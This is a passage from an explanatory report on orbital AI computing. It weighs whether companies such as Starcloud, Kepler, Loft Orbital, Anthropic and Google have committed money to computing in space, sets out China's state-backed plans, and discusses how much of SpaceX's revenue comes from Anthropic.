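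Other chipmakers may be preparing too. The research firm TrendForce told Chen (2026) that Samsung and TSMC are reportedly making small early batches of chips for AI in space (*SpaceX IPO set to lift industry in push for space-based AI*).

China's plans have government backing. Zhejiang Lab, which is working with Guoxing on the 2,800 satellites, is a state-supported research institute. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that the country's main state-owned space contractor intended to build gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure in space within five years. The 12 satellites launched in 2025 are tiny by comparison, and announcing a goal does not show that funding has been committed. But the competition helps SpaceX in Washington, where the FCC justified its approval partly by saying that Starmind would advance "American leadership in space and artificial intelligence".

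### Has any customer committed money?

Some customers have contracted for orbital computing, on a small scale and mostly to process data that satellites collect. In March, Johnston said that Starcloud's main committed contracts were for other spacecraft, particularly ones that observe the Earth or belong to the US military, according to The American Bazaar. Orbital computing is useful to these customers even if it costs more than a data center on the ground, because a satellite can analyze an image in space and send down only the result.

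Johnston also said that Starcloud was negotiating binding agreements with the largest cloud companies and would announce them within months. None appears to have become public by early December. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, found in May that Starcloud had disclosed no revenue. Sacra did identify one customer closer to the AI business, Crusoe, which rents out AI computers and plans to offer a limited number of GPUs on a Starcloud satellite in early 2027.

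In April, Kepler began offering customers computing in orbit on 40 Nvidia Jetson Orin modules aboard 10 satellites, according to Sacra's *Kepler and Axiom Normalize Orbital Procurement*. The modules are small computers used in robots and drones. Each draws at most about 60 watts, so all 40 together would use no more than 2% of the power of one AI1.

The largest order reported in 2026 was also for satellites rather than rented computing. In September, Loft Orbital and Abu Dhabi's Marlan Space awarded a $1 billion contract for 50 satellites with AI on board, or $20 million each, according to SatNews' *Loft Orbital and Marlan Space Award $1 Billion Contract* (2026). The satellites will probably process images and other data gathered in orbit, which is a different market from answering chatbot users.

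Anthropic has made no such commitment, but when it rented SpaceX's computers on the ground in May, it also "expressed interest" in helping to develop several gigawatts of computing in orbit. SpaceNews' *Anthropic to consider using SpaceX orbital data center satellites* points out that it gave no date or cost. Two gigawatts would take about 17,000 AI1 satellites. The statement did not oblige Anthropic to spend anything, and it was useful to SpaceX, which published its prospectus two weeks later.

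Anthropic is paying SpaceX for computers on the ground. It accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. That is more than the $3.75 billion due under the May contract, so Anthropic has probably rented more computers since then.

Google's $920 million a month also pays for a cloud service on the ground. Google has spent money on orbital computing only for its own Suncatcher prototype and launches. That research spending gives SpaceX no reason to expect Google to rent its satellites. If Suncatcher works, Google may not need to rent satellites from anyone.

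SpaceX could still go ahead without outside customers. Johnston expects it to use Starmind mainly for xAI and Tesla, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network* (2026). Johnston has an interest in saying so, because Starcloud wants the customers that SpaceX would not serve. If Johnston is right, SpaceX will be the first large buyer of orbital computing, and its shareholders will bear most of the loss if the satellites cost more than they are worth.
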